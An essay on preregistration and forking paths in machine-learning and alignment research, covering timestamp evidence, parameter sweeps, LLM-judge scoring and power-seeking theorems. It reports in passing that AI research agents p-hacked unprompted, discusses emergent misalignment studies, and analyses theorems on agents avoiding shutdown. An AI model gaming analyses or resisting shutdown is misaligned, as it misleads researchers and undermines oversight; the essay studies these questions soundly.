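In some machine-learning papers from 2026, researchers call their work preregistered because they saved a plan in their own repository. A repository is a project folder with a history recorded by a program such as Git. Each saved version, called a commit, has a date and a hash, which is a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Changing a single comma in a file changes its hash, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. Matching hashes therefore show that two copies are identical, but not when they were written.

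| Record of the plan | What outsiders can verify | What they must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| File date on the researcher's computer | Almost nothing, since the owner can reset it | When the researcher wrote the plan |
| Commit in a private repository | That the history, once published, is internally consistent | The dates, and that nobody rewrote the history |
| Commit in a public repository | The same, plus the date of any copy that others made at the time | The date, if nobody else made a copy |
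| Hash anchored in a public blockchain | That this exact file existed by the time of the block | That the researcher did not anchor rival plans as well |
| Deposit on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public registry | That the deposited file or hash existed by the registry's date | The timing of any changes recorded elsewhere |

File dates are the weakest evidence in the table. *The Recall Trap* (2026) declines to call a test preregistered if the only evidence is a dated working note, because "a file date is not a cryptographic anchor". It also withdraws an earlier draft's reference to a preregistration that did not exist.

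Commits are better evidence than file dates, but Git takes the date from the researcher's own computer. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), a study of software packages that language models invent, describes its commit times as "self-attested" and includes a log of 20 changes to the plan, 13 of them made before the first live check. *Layered Mutability* (2026) calls its registration "self-asserted" until the researchers deposit their repository in a public archive. The deposit would prevent changes to the history only from that day on, and the earlier dates would still come from the researchers' clock.

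A good record can also connect a plan to a particular run. For one experiment in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), the researchers committed their decision rules 18 seconds before starting the run, and the output file recorded which version of the project produced it. This is useful evidence that the run followed the committed rules, but it doesn't show what the researchers had tried earlier that day. For another experiment in the same project, they drafted the rules while the run was under way, though before reading any of its output.

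A timestamp on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers, removes the need to trust the researcher's clock. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, used OpenTimestamps, which anchors file hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. The anchor proves that a file existed by the time of the block. For three steps of the study, the block came 5 to 22 minutes after the first results, so the only evidence that the plan came first is Gracia's own logs.

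Even when a registration's date is secure, the main result may not follow the registered plan. Gracia reports that 95.5% of the testable corrections to European Union laws had not reached a legal training dataset, which still held the erroneous text. Gracia's search rule failed its first accuracy check, getting 24 of 30 cases right. Gracia then changed the rule without registering the new version, which got all 30 cases right in a fresh sample. Gracia disclosed the change, and the fresh sample makes it reasonable, but the 95.5% figure depends on the unregistered rule.

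OSF also supplies an independent date. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) registered hashes of its files there at four points over about 55 hours. It recorded amendments between those points in a private repository, so their timing is less secure. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses, exclusion rules and statistical models on OSF before querying any language model, along with a title for each experiment to use if it found nothing.

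### The run that nobody recorded

Each of these records can show, at best, that a plan existed by a certain time. Preregistration also requires that the researcher had not yet seen the results. Suppose a researcher runs an experiment on Monday, writes a plan on Tuesday that predicts what happened, registers it, and runs the experiment again on Wednesday. The OSF date is genuine, the hash matches, and Wednesday's output follows the plan, but nothing in the record shows that Monday's run took place.

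Researchers sometimes write preregistrations retrospectively, according to *Big little lies*, a compendium of p-hacking strategies. Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues found one meta-analysis whose team registered it after submitting the paper to a journal. The dates revealed the late registration in that case, but they would not in the Monday example.

Hiding a run made before registration would be hard in a clinical trial, because hospitals, ethics committees and patients all leave dated records. A toy model can run on a laptop in minutes and leave no trace outside it. With the same seeds and software, a run made after registration could match the earlier results to the last digit. Researchers could promise to take their seeds from a number that nobody can know in advance, such as the hash of a future Bitcoin block. This would prevent them from picking lucky seeds, but the earlier run would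 still have told them what usually happens.

A hash also conceals the file's contents, so a researcher could anchor ten plans with different predictions and later reveal only the one whose prediction came true. A registry that eventually publishes every entry makes this harder.

Lu tried to deal with unreported attempts by keeping a catalogue of every study in the project, including abandoned ones. It lists 18 concluded studies, 17 of them negative. This tells readers more than a single dated plan would, because it shows how many ideas failed. Lu acknowledges that the method assumes nobody has maliciously rewritten the repository's history, and suggests cryptographically signed commits or OpenTimestamps for less trusting settings. Those would make the history harder to fake, but the catalogue would still be missing any attempt that nobody recorded.

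For toy models, then, registration offers little protection against a researcher who sets out to deceive. It is more useful to an honest researcher, who might otherwise forget what they expected or convince themselves that a convenient analysis is the right one.

### Comparing the paper with the plan

Even a detailed plan with a secure date has no effect if nobody reads it. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only 34.3% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. The blog post *It's Ariely time* (2024) discusses a psychology paper about pledges whose abstract described the study as "pre-registered", although the registered plan did not match the analysis in the paper. Outside readers could establish this because the plan was public, but the journal had already published the paper.

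Lu wrote a program to block publication of a paper unless a registered plan predated the final results. In September 2026, four months after the first pilots, Lu found that none of the project's settings files loaded the program, and found no evidence that it had ever run. Lu then decided against switching it on. The program would have approved everything, and people might have trusted its approval. Its check for numerical claims found none in Lu's manuscript, which is full of them, and treated the "K" in "50K tokens" as kelvin, a unit of temperature.

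RegCheck, a tool by Cummins and colleagues, compares a paper with its registration but leaves the final judgement to a person. The user supplies both documents and chooses what to compare, such as sample size or the main outcome. The software splits the documents into short passages and retrieves those most relevant to each item. A language model then uses these passages to classify each item as a deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. The report includes the original passages so that the user can check the result.

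Cummins and colleagues illustrate this with an invented diabetes trial. RegCheck rates five of 11 items as consistent, three as deviating and three as having too little evidence. In one deviation, the main outcome switched from the average change in blood sugar to the share of patients below a threshold. In another, a kidney-function cut-off moved from 30 to 45, which a reviewer could easily miss.

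RegCheck has no accuracy figures yet. Cummins and colleagues report that in informal testing it was generally very accurate and often caught deviations that their own team members had missed, but they warn that it can also raise false alarms and overlook real changes. Their formal evaluation, still in progress, compares its output with the judgments of human raters, an imperfect standard because researchers disagree about what counts as a deviation. They also plan to test it on artificial documents with deliberate inconsistencies.

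RegCheck has ready-made lists of items for psychology, medicine, economics and animal research. Alignment researchers could define their own items, such as the number of seeds or the range of network widths. But the tool compares descriptions, so it would not detect code that differed from what both documents described. Cummins and colleagues are working on a way to compare planned analyses with the code.

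Toy-model researchers could avoid some of this difficulty by registering the code itself. Code is precise in Wicherts and colleagues' sense, because a computer can run it in only one way. If the output file records the code's hash, anyone can check which version ran. Researchers would still have to state in advance which results would support the hypothesis and which would count against it.

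## Forking paths in parameter sweeps and simulations

Registering the code establishes which program ran, but the researcher still picked its settings, possibly after trying many others. Toy-model studies involve many such choices, and most take only minutes to try. How much they distort a result depends on how much the researcher bases them on the data.

### One analysis out of many

Researchers accused of p-hacking often reply, truthfully, that they ran only one analysis. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain why this is not a full defence. A p-value is valid if the researcher chose the test before seeing the data, but not if they ran twenty tests and reported the best. Gelman and Loken consider a less obvious case, where the researcher looks at the data, chooses a sensible analysis for those data, and runs only that.

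They illustrate it with an invented study in which Democrats and Republicans take a short maths test, with questions framed around either health care or the military. The theory is that context affects performance. The researcher can explain an effect that appears only among men by saying that men are more ideological, or one that appears only among women by saying that women are more sensitive to context.

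If context makes no difference and the researcher tests only the sex that shows the larger gap, their chance of a false positive is 1 − 0.95² = 9.75%, the same as if they had tested both sexes and reported the better result.

Gelman and Loken regret the word "fishing" because honest researchers who know they ran only one test conclude that the problem doesn't apply to them. Gelman (2016) argues in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values* that readers need to know what analyses the researcher would have run if the data had been different, as well as which ones they did run. Even full disclosure of every run would omit this information, which a plan written beforehand supplies.

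Small freedoms add up quickly. In the simulations by Simmons and colleagues, which started with two groups of 20 people, letting the researcher report either of two correlated outcomes or their average raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Letting the researcher add ten people per group when the first result was not significant raised it to 7.7%, the option of adjusting for gender raised it to 11.7%, and the option of dropping one of three conditions raised it to 12.6%. Few reviewers would object to any one of these choices, yet combining all four pushed the rate above 60%.

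### Choices in a toy-model study

Suppose a researcher asks whether weight decay, a penalty that keeps a network's weights small, makes the superposition network store more features. They must make at least eight decisions.

| Choice | Some defensible options |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Five features in two dimensions or fifty in ten; ReLU or another activation function |
| Sparsity | A single level, a few levels or a fine grid |
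| Training length | A fixed number of steps, or until the error stops falling |
| Seeds | How many to use, and whether to drop runs that trained badly |
| Metric | Number of features stored, reconstruction error, or the geometry of the weights |
| Stopping point | Stop after the planned runs, or add more while the result is unclear |
| Threshold | How large a feature's weights must be before it counts as stored |
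| Figure | Which panel goes in the main text and which in the appendix |

Eight choices with only two options each give 2⁸ = 256 versions of the study. Elhage and colleagues dropped the worst of ten networks and averaged the rest, but averaging all ten or keeping only the best would also have been reasonable.

Forking paths arise here as they do in the maths-test study. A researcher counts stored features, sees that weight decay increases the count, and writes the paper. If the count had not changed, they would have looked at the reconstruction error, and then perhaps at the geometry. They never calculated either, so they have no unreported results to disclose.

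### The arithmetic of a sweep

Now suppose the researcher fixes every choice except sparsity. They compare networks with and without weight decay at 20 sparsity levels, using ten seeds per group and a 5% significance test at each level. If weight decay has no effect and the tests are independent, the researcher has a 64% chance of getting at least one significant result.

The best level will also seem to have a sizable effect. Among 20 estimates that differ only by chance, the highest is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Suppose the number of stored features varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two averages of ten networks then has a standard deviation of about 0.22, so weight decay will seem to add about 0.42 features at the best level.

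Running more seeds makes false positives smaller but no less frequent. With 40 seeds per group, the best level's apparent gain halves to 0.21 features, but the significance test becomes twice as sensitive. The best level is therefore still 1.9 standard deviations above zero, and the chance of a false positive is still 64%. With 1,000 seeds per group, the largest spurious gain would be about 0.04 features, which few people would care about. Readers who check the size of an effect as well as its p-value are therefore partly protected.

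Running more seeds at one setting doesn't show whether a result holds at others. The five-feature superposition network stores all its features at 90% sparsity but drops some when inputs are denser. A researcher who reported only the 90% setting could claim that "the network stores every feature", and every extra seed and replication at that setting would support the claim, even though it is false for denser inputs.

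For toy models, this is probably the bigger danger. Gelman and Loken say that multiple comparisons matter much less when real differences are large and measurement error is small, and a toy-model researcher can often arrange both. A pentagon that appears with nearly every seed isn't a statistical fluke, but it may appear only in a narrow range of settings, and correcting p-values doesn't show how wide that range is.

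The 64% figure also assumes independent tests, which is rarely true of a sweep. Networks at neighbouring sparsities tend to behave alike, and researchers often reuse the same seeds at every level. Simmons and colleagues found a false-positive rate of 9.5% when testing two correlated outcomes and their average, compared with the 14.3% expected from three independent tests. The table shows how correlation changes the rate for 20 tests when every pair is equally correlated.

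| Correlation between tests | Chance of at least one false positive | Average number of significant levels when there is at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 42% | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 16% | 6.4 |
| 1 | 5% | 20 |

Each sweep produces one false positive on average, however correlated the runs are, since 20 × 5% = 1. Correlation makes them occur together, so a researcher with highly correlated runs is less likely to be misled. But when false positives do occur, about six levels will agree, which looks like a robust effect. Using different seeds at each level removes one source of this correlation.

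### How a useless method can win

Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) ran a simulation counterpart to psychology's Beatles experiment in *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*. They invented AINET, a method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient has a disease. It modifies the elastic net, an established technique, in a way that sounds sensible but that they expected to bring no benefit. In their preregistered simulation study, AINET performed almost identically to the elastic net.

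They then made AINET look superior in three steps. First, they changed the simulated data, making most variables irrelevant and adding a non-linear effect, until AINET beat one of its rivals in some conditions. Next, they removed the elastic net from the comparison because AINET hardly improved on it. Finally, they reported only the conditions where data were scarce relative to the number of variables. They could offer a plausible excuse for each step. For the last, they could say that journals want concise papers.

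A toy-model researcher could make a preferred method look better by adjusting the invented data, dropping an awkward baseline and choosing a favourable panel. Pawel and colleagues also list changing the seed until the preferred method wins, which works best with few runs. They add that theorists similarly tend to study when a method is optimal rather than when it fails.

Pawel and colleagues set out to mislead, so their study shows that misleading results are possible but not how common they are. In *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) surveyed 115 biostatistics articles. They argue that most studies of computational methods are exploratory, even when researchers present them as confirmatory. They consider exploration essential and the first evaluation of a new method inherently exploratory, but they object to researchers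 presenting their results as more reliable than they are.

### Specifications, stopping points and judges

Vaccaro tested whether language models show anchoring, people's tendency to give estimates close to a number they have just seen. The study ran 2,430 specifications, combining nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the anchor and a sensible answer, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. On the study's index, zero means no anchoring, and people usually score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ranged from negative values, where the estimate moved away from the anchor, to values above 1.

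A researcher could conclude that models anchor like people, do not anchor at all, or show the reverse effect, depending on which specifications they reported. They could even pick three models from different companies that happened to agree and present that agreement as evidence that the finding generalises.

But the range of results is not a false-positive rate. If all 2,430 specifications had the same true value and differed only by independent noise, the highest and lowest results would still typically be about 3.5 standard deviations above and below that value. Some of the spread probably also reflects real differences between models and questions. Vaccaro calls the demonstration illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor.

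A single choice can reverse a conclusion. In grokking, for example, a small network suddenly starts solving new problems long after it has memorised its training examples. In *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) trained networks on modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, and tracked the effective rank of each network's embedding, which is roughly the number of independent directions it uses to represent its inputs. Some researchers measure effective rank at the moment of grokking and treat it as a property of the finished network.

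Truong found that the rank kept falling for tens of thousands of steps afterwards, so the early measurement was three to five times too high. Two networks with slightly different limits on the size of their weights had ranks of about 46 and 48 at grokking, but about 42 and 12 after long training. Anyone who had stopped at grokking would have concluded that the limit hardly mattered. In transformers, the early measurement was 1.3 to 1.5 times too high.

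Truong does not claim that any published study reached a reversed conclusion this way, and notes that careful researchers follow the whole training run. Preregistration would not have prevented the error, because a researcher could register "effective rank at the moment of grokking" in good faith, follow the plan, and still measure the wrong thing.

Registration was more useful for a different claim in the same paper. In one kind of network, Truong found a perfect negative rank correlation (−1.0) between the weight limit and the final effective rank, which looked like a general law. A preregistered test on transformers gave a correlation of +0.14, and Truong reported that the law failed outside the original setting.

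The measured rate of emergent misalignment depends heavily on which questions a researcher asks. Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that training a language model to write insecure code could make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. In their main experiment, the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on eight questions they had selected, but only about 6% of the time on a preregistered set of 48. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

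It also depends on the judge, a second language model that scores the answers according to written instructions. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, a forum post based on a class project at Georgia Tech, describes models trained on ordinary datasets. The team scored each model's answers to the 48 questions twice, once with the original instructions and once with their own.

The original instructions led the judge to count some odd but not malicious answers as misaligned. For example, a model trained on fantasy stories answered serious questions with fiction, and other models replied in database code. The new instructions described the training data and told the judge to look for a generally misaligned persona. The measured rates of misalignment fell, most notably for the fiction-trained model's answers to requests for illegal recommendations.

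The team wrote the new instructions after reading the answers, so their lower rates also come from a scoring rule fitted to the data. In a comment on the post, one of the original researchers said that they too had revised their instructions many times and checked the results by hand. The researcher argued that the scoring rule matters more for comparing the effect's strength between models than for showing that the effect exists.

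Both teams had good reason to read answers before settling on a rule, since no one can tell whether a judge measures the right thing without reading what it scores. They could avoid tuning the rule to the result by developing it on one set of answers, freezing it, and scoring a new set.

### When a run costs a dollar

Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, propose using language models as stand-ins for people in economic experiments. In a passage Vaccaro quotes, they say it is hard to see the benefit of preregistration when an experiment costs $1 and takes 30 seconds.

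Horton and colleagues regard this work as closer to economic theory than to data collection, and compare it to building a toy model. A researcher cheaply explores many scenarios, finds a promising pattern and then tests it on people. Horton and colleagues also provide software for rerunning the experiments on almost any model.

Horton and colleagues check some results by varying the set-up. In one experiment, they asked simulated people whether it is fair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels after a storm. They repeated it in ten languages, with ten similar scenarios, and with ten more that they had a model write to elicit different answers.

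Vaccaro replies that low costs make preregistration more necessary. Recruiting human participants is expensive, which limits how many versions of a study a researcher can try. When runs are nearly free, a registered plan can replace that limit. Vaccaro also points to meta-analysis, which is inexpensive to redo and where registration now has wide support. But this is a weak precedent, because all 100 registered meta-analyses that Sandoval-Lentisco and colleagues examined departed from their plans.

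Horton and colleagues' argument is stronger when a later study will test the result outside the simulation. If their simulated shoppers suggest a false hypothesis, an experiment with real shoppers can expose it. Vaccaro's reply is stronger when the simulation is itself the evidence. This is often true of papers about how small networks store features, where no later test follows because the small network is what the researcher set out to study.

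Low costs also help critics, who can try neighbouring settings themselves. Vaccaro doubts that many will, since reviewers are short of time and, unlike the researcher, don't know which settings have been tried. But if a run costs a dollar, the researcher can afford to run the whole grid and publish it, which removes much of the need to choose among settings.

AI agents that carry out research make the problem more pressing because they reduce both the labour and the computing cost of trying another version. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, cite studies in which such systems often p-hacked without being told to. One advantage of using agents is that the software running the experiments can log every attempt automatically.

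### Fixing the grid or publishing all of it

To register a sweep, the researcher lists the sparsity levels, seeds and metric, and states which result will decide the claim. In the weight-decay example, they could name one level or the average across all 20, which would return the false-positive rate to 5%. To claim an effect at whichever levels show one, they can require p < 0.0025 at each level. This keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 5% however correlated the runs are.

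Vaccaro suggests registering a set of specifications along with a rule for combining their results, such as a pooled average or the worst case. If later steps depend on early results, the researcher can register the decision rule, such as using harder questions if accuracy in a pilot is above 90%. Vaccaro's template also asks how many prompts and models the researcher tried before registering.

Pawel and colleagues recommend registering simulation protocols, mainly because registration provides a minimum level of transparency. They doubt it will work as well as it does for studies of people or animals, because researchers can write the protocol after seeing the results.

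Researchers can publish the result at every setting without registering anything. If weight decay helped at one sparsity level out of 20, readers would see the other 19 and discount the success. They would also see where a real effect begins and ends, which a registered test at a single level would not show. A phase diagram like the one in the superposition paper shows how results change as two parameters vary.

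The weakness is that the researcher decides what counts as the full grid. They may have tried other architectures first, or chosen a range of sparsities where they had already seen the effect. Thomas and colleagues make the same objection to robustness checks in general. If the researcher selects which checks to run and report, agreement among them is weak evidence of what the omitted checks would show.

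A specification curve extends full reporting to the other choices in a study. The researcher calculates the result for every defensible combination of choices, sorts the results from lowest to highest, and marks which choices produced each one. Across the 256 versions of the weight-decay study, readers might find that weight decay helps only when the threshold for counting a feature as stored is low.

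The curve gives every version equal weight, so a researcher could pad it with near-duplicates that give the same result. Registering the list of options in advance would prevent this, so registration complements full reporting here.

Pawel and colleagues also suggest blinding, which is standard in particle physics. Someone else shuffles the method labels, and the researcher settles the analysis without knowing which method is which. This addresses forking paths because the researcher can adapt the analysis to the data but can't tell which choices favour their hypothesis. Blinding would not work for every toy model. For example, networks trained with weight decay have smaller weights, so anyone who inspected them would probably guess the labels.

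### Reserved seeds

A researcher can also explore freely and then test the result on new runs. In the weight-decay example, they would search all 20 sparsity levels with seeds 1 to 10, choose the level with the largest gain, and train new networks at that level with seeds 11 to 50. If weight decay does nothing, the expected gain falls from 0.42 features in the search to zero in the new runs, and the new test has a 5% false-positive rate. The new runs take 80 extra networks, compared with 400 for the original sweep.

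The second set of runs has to be new. Pawel and colleagues warn that repeating a simulation with more runs but the same starting seed regenerates the earlier data and adds to them. The lucky results from the search would then count again in the test.

Reserved seeds remove the exaggeration that comes from picking the best of many noisy results. A researcher can still choose the one sparsity level where a real effect is strongest, so reserved seeds work best alongside a full report of the sweep. Outsiders also cannot check whether anyone looked at the reserved seeds early.

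### Waiting for the next model

Thomas and colleagues designed a protocol for research in which a language model labels or generates data, and outsiders can check that it was followed. The researcher develops the procedure on existing models, then registers the prompts, settings and analysis, along with rules defining which future models are eligible. The researcher then runs the confirmatory test on the first eligible model released afterwards. Because that model does not exist at registration, no one can have secretly run the test on it beforehand, a possibility that an ordinary timestamp leaves open.

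Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models labelled 100 peer reviews from 2020 as written by a human or by AI. The researchers assumed that people had written all of them because the reviews predate public chatbots. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged which day was lower in calories. No one had tried to change the participants' diets, and the later day was lower about half the time.

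They ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a combination as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or chose the later day in at least 53% of pairs. The next model failed to reproduce the hack in 17 of 23 review cases (74%) and 32 of 44 diary cases (73%).

Thomas and colleagues followed the protocol themselves. They registered the study on 25 March 2026, before the last six models came out. The first of these, Grok 4.20, appeared six days later, and six of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model failed on it.

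The 73% figure is less impressive than it sounds. A model guessing at random would choose the later day in at least 53 of 100 pairs about 31% of the time, and a conventional significance test would require 59. Only two diary results were that high. About a quarter of all diary results reached 53%, so a combination picked at random would have fallen below that on the next model about as often as the hacks did.

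Success on one model therefore hardly predicts success on the next, as the protocol requires. But most of the diary hacks may have been noise, and fresh diaries might have exposed them just as well as a new model. Thomas and colleagues compared the protocol with re-measuring the same model on resampled data, but only on how well each detects real effects, and found no detectable difference.

The protection comes from committing to one procedure. Waiting for a newer model would not be enough, because at least one hack worked on four of the six models released after registration. Even when researchers deliberately registered the most promising hack, the protocol blocked at least 60% of such hacks. A researcher could also register many procedures privately and reveal only the one that worked, but Thomas and colleagues note that AsPredicted, a registration site, blocks near-duplicates and that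 OSF eventually makes registrations public.

Waiting for a new model adds a short delay, with a median of about ten days for someone registering on a random day during the study period. Interpreting a failure is harder, because an effect that vanishes on the next model may never have existed, or may have existed in the old model but not the new one. The protocol therefore suits claims about language models in general better than claims about a particular model.

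Emergent misalignment researchers could preregister a study by freezing the training data, questions and judge before the next suitable model comes out. Toy-model researchers train their own networks, so they have no release to wait for. Their nearest equivalent is to register a claim and then test it on a task or architecture they have not tried, preferably one chosen by another team. Truong's transformer test was a version of this, and it exposed an overgeneralisation that extra seeds on the original network would not have revealed.

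## Which exploratory and theoretical claims registration can help

A registered test on an untried architecture, like Truong's, is useful when a researcher claims that a result holds beyond the network where they found it. Registration does little for some of the other kinds of claim that theorists and toy-model researchers make.

### Four kinds of claim

Research on superposition includes claims of four kinds.

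| Kind of claim | Example | What settles it | What registration adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem | A purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions | A valid proof | Nothing to the proof's validity |
| Possibility | A network can store two features in one dimension | One honest example | Almost nothing |
| Frequency or conditions | Small networks store every feature once inputs are sparse enough | Results across a stated range of settings | The researcher can't choose the range to suit the results |
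| Transfer | Language models store features in the same way | Tests on language models | The researcher can't pick the models or measurements that happen to agree |

A mathematician might try fifty conjectures and publish the only one they can prove. Nobody needs to correct the proof for the other 49, because its validity doesn't depend on what else the mathematician tried. If the proof contains a mistake, a careful reader or a proof-checking program would find it, but a registered plan would not. In *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024) recommend registration for controlled experiments and performance benchmarks, but even they think a theory paper is unlikely to benefit. Nosek works at the Center for Open Science, which runs the OSF registry.

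One example is enough to prove a possibility claim. If Elhage and colleagues had found superposition in only one of 1,000 trained networks, it would still be true that superposition can occur. The example does have to be real. The Beatles experiment seemed to show that a song made people younger, but the result was a fluke. Toy-model researchers can usually rule out flukes by inspecting the weights and checking by hand that the network does what they claim.

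According to *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023), most hypotheses in language-processing research are that a technique can improve results in some implementation. To refute such a hypothesis, a researcher would have to rule out every implementation. Similarly, a registered search that found no superposition in ten settings would not show that superposition is impossible.

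Readers may easily take "can" to mean "usually does". A researcher who found superposition in one network out of 1,000 and presented that network as typical would be making a false claim about how often superposition occurs, even though the example is real.

When a claim is about how often a property appears, or under what conditions, a researcher can run a large sweep and report only the settings that fit. Registering the range of settings in advance prevents this, but doesn't ensure that the range is sensible. Lange and colleagues cite a similar problem in statistics, where defining the population of datasets to which a comparison of methods should apply is very hard. The population is even less obvious for toy models, because researchers invent the data. A property might appear in 30% of the settings on one grid and 80% on another, and both figures would be correct.

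Transfer claims are exposed to selection too, because a researcher can look for the toy model's pattern in several language models, at many layers and with different measurements, and report only the places where it appears. These claims also warrant more doubt from the start. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, observe that findings about simple neural networks rarely generalise to the more complex models used in practice.

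### Choosing definitions until the theorem follows

A theorist's flexibility is in choosing definitions and assumptions, and a well-known set of theorems about power-seeking shows how much can depend on those choices.

Many alignment researchers argue that an AI agent with almost any goal would have reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, since both help with most goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set out to prove a version of this. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function R assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects the most reward possible. They define the power of a state s as

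POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent values future rewards, and V* is the total reward an optimal agent would collect starting from s. E is an average over possible reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent does not control where it starts, and the factor in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power is then the agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals.

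Turner and colleagues also had to define "most". They take any reward function and consider every way of shuffling its rewards among the states. One action is better than another for "most" reward functions if it is better under at least as many of these shuffles as it is worse.

Suppose an agent can shut down permanently or enter a room and settle in one of three spots, A, B or C. It cares only about its long-run average reward, so it chooses whichever of the four outcomes has the highest reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to them. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of these, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other 18, or 75%.

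In the general proof, whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with A's gives a shuffle in which A has the highest. Each shuffle in which shutdown comes first is paired with one in which A does, so shutdown cannot beat the alternatives in most shuffles. By similar reasoning, Turner and colleagues show that optimal agents in Pac-Man tend to avoid dying immediately, even though most of the reward functions are nothing like the game's score.

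This result depends on representing shutdown as a single state. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), the philosopher Thorstad replaces that state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave. There it does harmless things such as counting sheep. In the example above, if Dreamland has nine states and the agent can stay in any of them, the highest reward falls in Dreamland 75% of the time. The same kind of proof then shows that most reward functions favour something very close to shutdown.

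Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders of the theorems with two unattractive options. They can accept that most agents would choose Dreamland, in which case designers could make agents safe by telling them about it. Or they can reply that an intelligent agent would see the Dreamland states as nearly identical and value them alike. But then we can predict little about what an agent will do by counting states, which the original argument relied on.

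Turner and colleagues also chose their definition of power. An existing measure, empowerment, reflects how strongly an agent's actions can influence what it later observes. They argue for their own measure partly by constructing small environments where empowerment gives counterintuitive answers and theirs does not. Theorists have good reason to work this way, since a definition of power that contradicted ordinary judgements would be little use, but it means they settle on definitions after seeing what follows from them.

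In an appendix, Turner and colleagues describe an environment where the direction that gives an agent more power depends on how capable the agent is. Going left leads to a choice of two outcomes, both easy to find. Going right leads to three, but two of those require finding a single correct action among an astronomical number. A perfect agent has more power on the right, whereas an agent that is still learning has more on the left. In another appendix, they show that an action can give the agent more power and still be optimal less often. With random rewards, one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and the other to one with a power of 2/3, yet the second move is optimal twice as often.

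Registering the definitions beforehand would have shown readers where the project began. But mathematicians often discover the right definition by attempting the proof, and requiring them to keep the first one would produce worse theorems. Readers can also see a theorem's assumptions in its statement, an advantage they lack with a p-hacked experiment. Thorstad, for example, needed only the published paper to construct Dreamland.

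Readers still cannot see which definitions the theorists tried and abandoned because the result failed under them. Besançon and colleagues suggest that researchers whose work doesn't suit a fixed plan could log their design choices as they go, as in an open laboratory notebook. A theorist's log might record that the result holds when shutdown is one state and reverses when it is nine, which would be more useful than a registered plan to use one state.

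### From optimal policies to trained agents

The theorems are about optimal policies, and a trained AI system rarely has one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this and write that their results "do not mathematically *prove*" that superintelligent agents will seek power. They also note that counting shuffles gives each one equal weight, although designers try to write good reward functions and so are more likely to choose some shuffles than others. They still expect their main conclusions to generalise, and conjecture that optimal agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

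Thorstad illustrates the problem with equal weighting by imagining someone who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. The person values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping these values would make the person a robber, so robbery ranks highest in half of the possible shuffles of the values. If we add blackmail and murder as options, a crime ranks highest in three-quarters of the shuffles, but the person is no more likely to commit one. The count doesn't account for how people come to have their values, or how training gives an agent its goals.

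In a sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality. They considered decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including some that learn from experience, and found that the tendency to seek power depends on whether changing a parameter, such as the reward, can redirect the agent's behaviour. They also strengthened the original result for the environment that Turner and colleagues used as an example, showing that avoiding shutdown is optimal there for at least three-quarters of the shuffles, rather than at least half.

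Turner has since become more critical of the first paper, saying that its focus on optimal policies is misleading and that it wrongly treats reward as what a trained agent pursues. Turner still considers the theorems informative about agents that plan towards their own goals, and thinks the sequel is more likely to apply to realistic training.

These criticisms concern the step from the theorems to trained systems and don't identify an error in the proofs. That step is a transfer claim, which researchers could test. They could register the training method, the environments, a set of rewards that designers might plausibly write, and how agents shut down, and then count how many trained agents avoid shutdown. Registration would matter here because the choice of environments could easily decide the result, as the number of shutdown states does in the theorem.

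### Objections to registering models and theories

MacEachern and Van Zandt argued in 2019 that preregistering modelling exercises may not be useful. Bell and Kampman cite them when discussing the search for good training settings, which is usually treated as exploratory and is hard to predict. Bell and Kampman suggest registering the range of settings to search, or the method for choosing among them, instead of the settings themselves. Alternatively, researchers can run preliminary experiments and keep them clearly separate from the later test.

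Gelman, who did much to publicise forking paths, says that a complete plan would not work for his own research in political science or statistical methods. He and his colleagues noticed many of their most important results only after spending a long time with the data. But he distinguishes a complete plan, which guards against multiple comparisons, from a short public note that a study is under way, which lets readers learn about the failures as well as the successes. He thinks he could reasonably post such notes. Toy-model researchers could do the same with almost no effort, though a note would not stop them from choosing a favourable sparsity level.

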